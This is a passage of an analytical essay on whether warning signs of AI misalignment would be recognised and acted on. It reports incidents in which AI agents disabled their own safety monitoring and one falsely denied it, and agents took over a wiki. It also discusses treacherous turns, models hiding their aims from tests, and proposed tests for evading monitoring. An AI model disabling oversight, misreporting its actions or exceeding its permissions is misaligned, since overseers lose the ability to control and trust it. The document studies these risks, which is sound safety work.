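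None of the published accounts shows an AI that had been planning a takeover and misjudged its chances, which is the situation titotal's models describe. Most fit a simpler explanation, that the AIs were too persistent in trying to finish a task. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes how, in October, two agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One then falsely denied it. OpenAI suggested that this might be "benign" over-persistence, but said it had no "satisfying explanation".

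The two explanations predict different behavior. An agent that is merely too persistent should remove safeguards only when they get in the way of its task, while one that wants to escape oversight should also remove safeguards that don't, especially if it thinks nobody will find out. Developers could test this by giving agents easy chances to switch off monitoring that has no effect on the task. The false denial doesn't show which explanation is right, because an agent might misreport its work out of confusion or because its training rewarded reports of success. OpenAI says it is developing tests of whether its models tend to evade monitoring.

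The 19 cases also don't show how common such behaviour is. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Frontier AI 'Incidents' go from a Trickle to a Flood*, cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of episodes. People outside the companies can't calculate a rate from either figure because they don't know how many tasks the agents attempted. The figures may also count different things, since an episode under investigation may turn out to be harmless.

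A wider collection, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, grades cases from several sources by how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop them. Its compilers warn that they can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or didn't report. Any such list leaves out the misbehaviour that AIs hid best, so it can show that some systems make mistakes that expose them, but not that all do.

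### Would people recognise a warning?

In 2017, Yudkowsky argued that people might not act even on strong signs. His essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* describes an experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which smoke entered a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. The smoke was reported by 75 per cent of students who were alone, but by only 10 per cent of those who sat with two actors pretending not to care.

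Yudkowsky concluded that a fire alarm lets everyone know that everyone else knows about the fire, so nobody feels foolish for leaving the building. Smoke is evidence of a fire, but it doesn't have this effect. He thought there would be no such alarm for AGI, and that experts would keep disagreeing about how close it was until it was very close or already there. His essay was about signs that AGI is near rather than signs that it is dangerous, but the same problem could affect both.

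Everyone noticed the Hugging Face attack, but people drew different conclusions from it. Nate Soares, co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, called it a warning shot against making AI any smarter. Zahra Timsah, who runs an AI governance company, said that developers needed stronger safeguards before a system starts work, like the seat belts and brakes in a car. OpenAI mainly concluded that security and safety had to keep pace with ability. Ortutay and colleagues describe the news as a told-you-so moment for researchers who had long wanted AI development to slow down. The attack confirmed what each side already believed, so it was not much of a warning.

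titotal expected a stronger reaction. The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed about 3,000 people and changed airport security for decades, and the Chernobyl accident held back nuclear power despite a fairly low death toll. The incidents that OpenAI published mostly concerned data, money and computer systems, so they don't test whether deaths caused by a rogue AI would have the same effect. They did lead to some action. Parekh reported in late September that OpenAI had paused training on its most capable models for the second time since July.

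People can also start to ignore repeated warnings. titotal thought people could laugh off one feeble attack, but would surely recognize the danger if each attack was stronger than the last. That is plausible if the attacks get stronger quickly, but if the change is slow, each one may look much like the one before. According to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI kept quiet about its agents taking over a German wiki because the incident was "similar to the ones we'd shared". The public learned of it from outside researchers.

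OpenAI has since adopted a framework for disclosing such cases. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) covers the first reports under it. But the framework is voluntary, and Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune that the US transparency laws passed so far wouldn't cover these events. A company could therefore see a warning and choose not to disclose it, leaving others unable to interpret it.

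Bostrom worried about a different mistake. People might see AI become safer as it gets smarter, and conclude that more intelligence always brings more safety, shortly before that stops being true. In the early years the trend may be real, since a better driverless car crashes less often. After years of this, people who had predicted disaster would look foolish and large industries would depend on the technology, which would make the wrong conclusion easier to accept.

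### Would the lessons hold for stronger systems?

Ruthenis, who believes general intelligence is all or nothing, doubts that experiments on a weak general AI would teach researchers much, even if they watched it closely. *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* gives three reasons.

Habits would still control most of a weak general AI's behaviour, so the effect of its general core would be "a rounding error". Safety techniques that ignored the core would therefore seem to work, and techniques that focused on it would seem a waste of effort. Researchers would keep getting better at controlling the habits, but the core would eventually control the AI's behaviour instead.

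Researchers may also have no weak version to study, if plentiful computing power makes the first core strong within a single training run. Ruthenis considers stopping the run as soon as a core appears and experimenting on the weak system. To do that, researchers would have to pause training often and look inside the model with tools they didn't have in 2023. Even then, the weak system might be almost able to cause a catastrophe.

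Finally, researchers may not recognise a weak general AI when they have one. An AI that produces only gibberish is certainly not general, and one that has just taken over the world certainly is. Ruthenis thinks it is very hard to tell from the outside whether an AI between those extremes is general.

The argument about habits is the most important of the three, and a milder form of it holds even if generality comes in degrees. Lessons would then go out of date gradually, and researchers could adjust their techniques when they see them starting to fail. Language models were weak for years, which counts against the worry about sudden strength. But if Ruthenis is right that they have no core, their history is little evidence of how the first core will behave. Failing to recognise a weak general AI matters less if developers test every powerful system as though it were general. Ruthenis also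 agrees that a safely weak general AI would be helpful, as long as researchers experiment on the right part of it.

Lessons from weak general AI could fail to carry over to stronger AI even without a hidden core or any deception. *Treacherous Turn* distinguishes its subject from a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities spread to many new domains but the good behaviour it learned earlier does not. Such an AI need not have been pretending, because its training never determined how it would behave in those domains.

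*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues, Anthropic, May 2026) reports experiments on older versions of Claude that bear on how far good behaviour spreads. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero, although giving advice is quite different from facing the dilemma. Training on stories about AIs behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the model's score on that test, but not its results in separate audits.

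That last result shows how developers could misuse a warning shot. If they respond to a failure by training the model on more examples of the same failure, they may stop that failure without fixing its cause. The next test would look reassuring, but the problem might reappear in a form nobody had thought to test. Teaching the reasons behind good behaviour seems to work better, but these experiments measured how well the training carries over to new situations, not to more capable models.

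The later publication, Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), is less encouraging. Lindsey wrote that alignment training, which is meant to make a model behave as its developers intend, "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the work of Kutasov and colleagues, who found that some methods generalized well and one didn't. But if good behaviour often fails to carry over from one setting to another within a single model, developers have little reason to assume it will carry over from a weak model to a much stronger one.

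Lessons about people and procedures may stay useful longer than lessons about a model's character. After the incidents, OpenAI blocked its models from the live internet during training and testing, improved its grading and extended its monitoring. Graders that miss cheating will be a problem however capable the model is, so finding and fixing them is worthwhile. A stronger model may still find ways around each of these measures.

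Researchers could test directly whether lessons from weaker models carry over to stronger ones by giving the same safety training to a series of increasingly capable models and testing each one in settings the training didn't cover. If the training helped less as the models became more capable, developers would learn that the method was failing while they could still replace it. However, a model able to hide its aims might still pass the tests.
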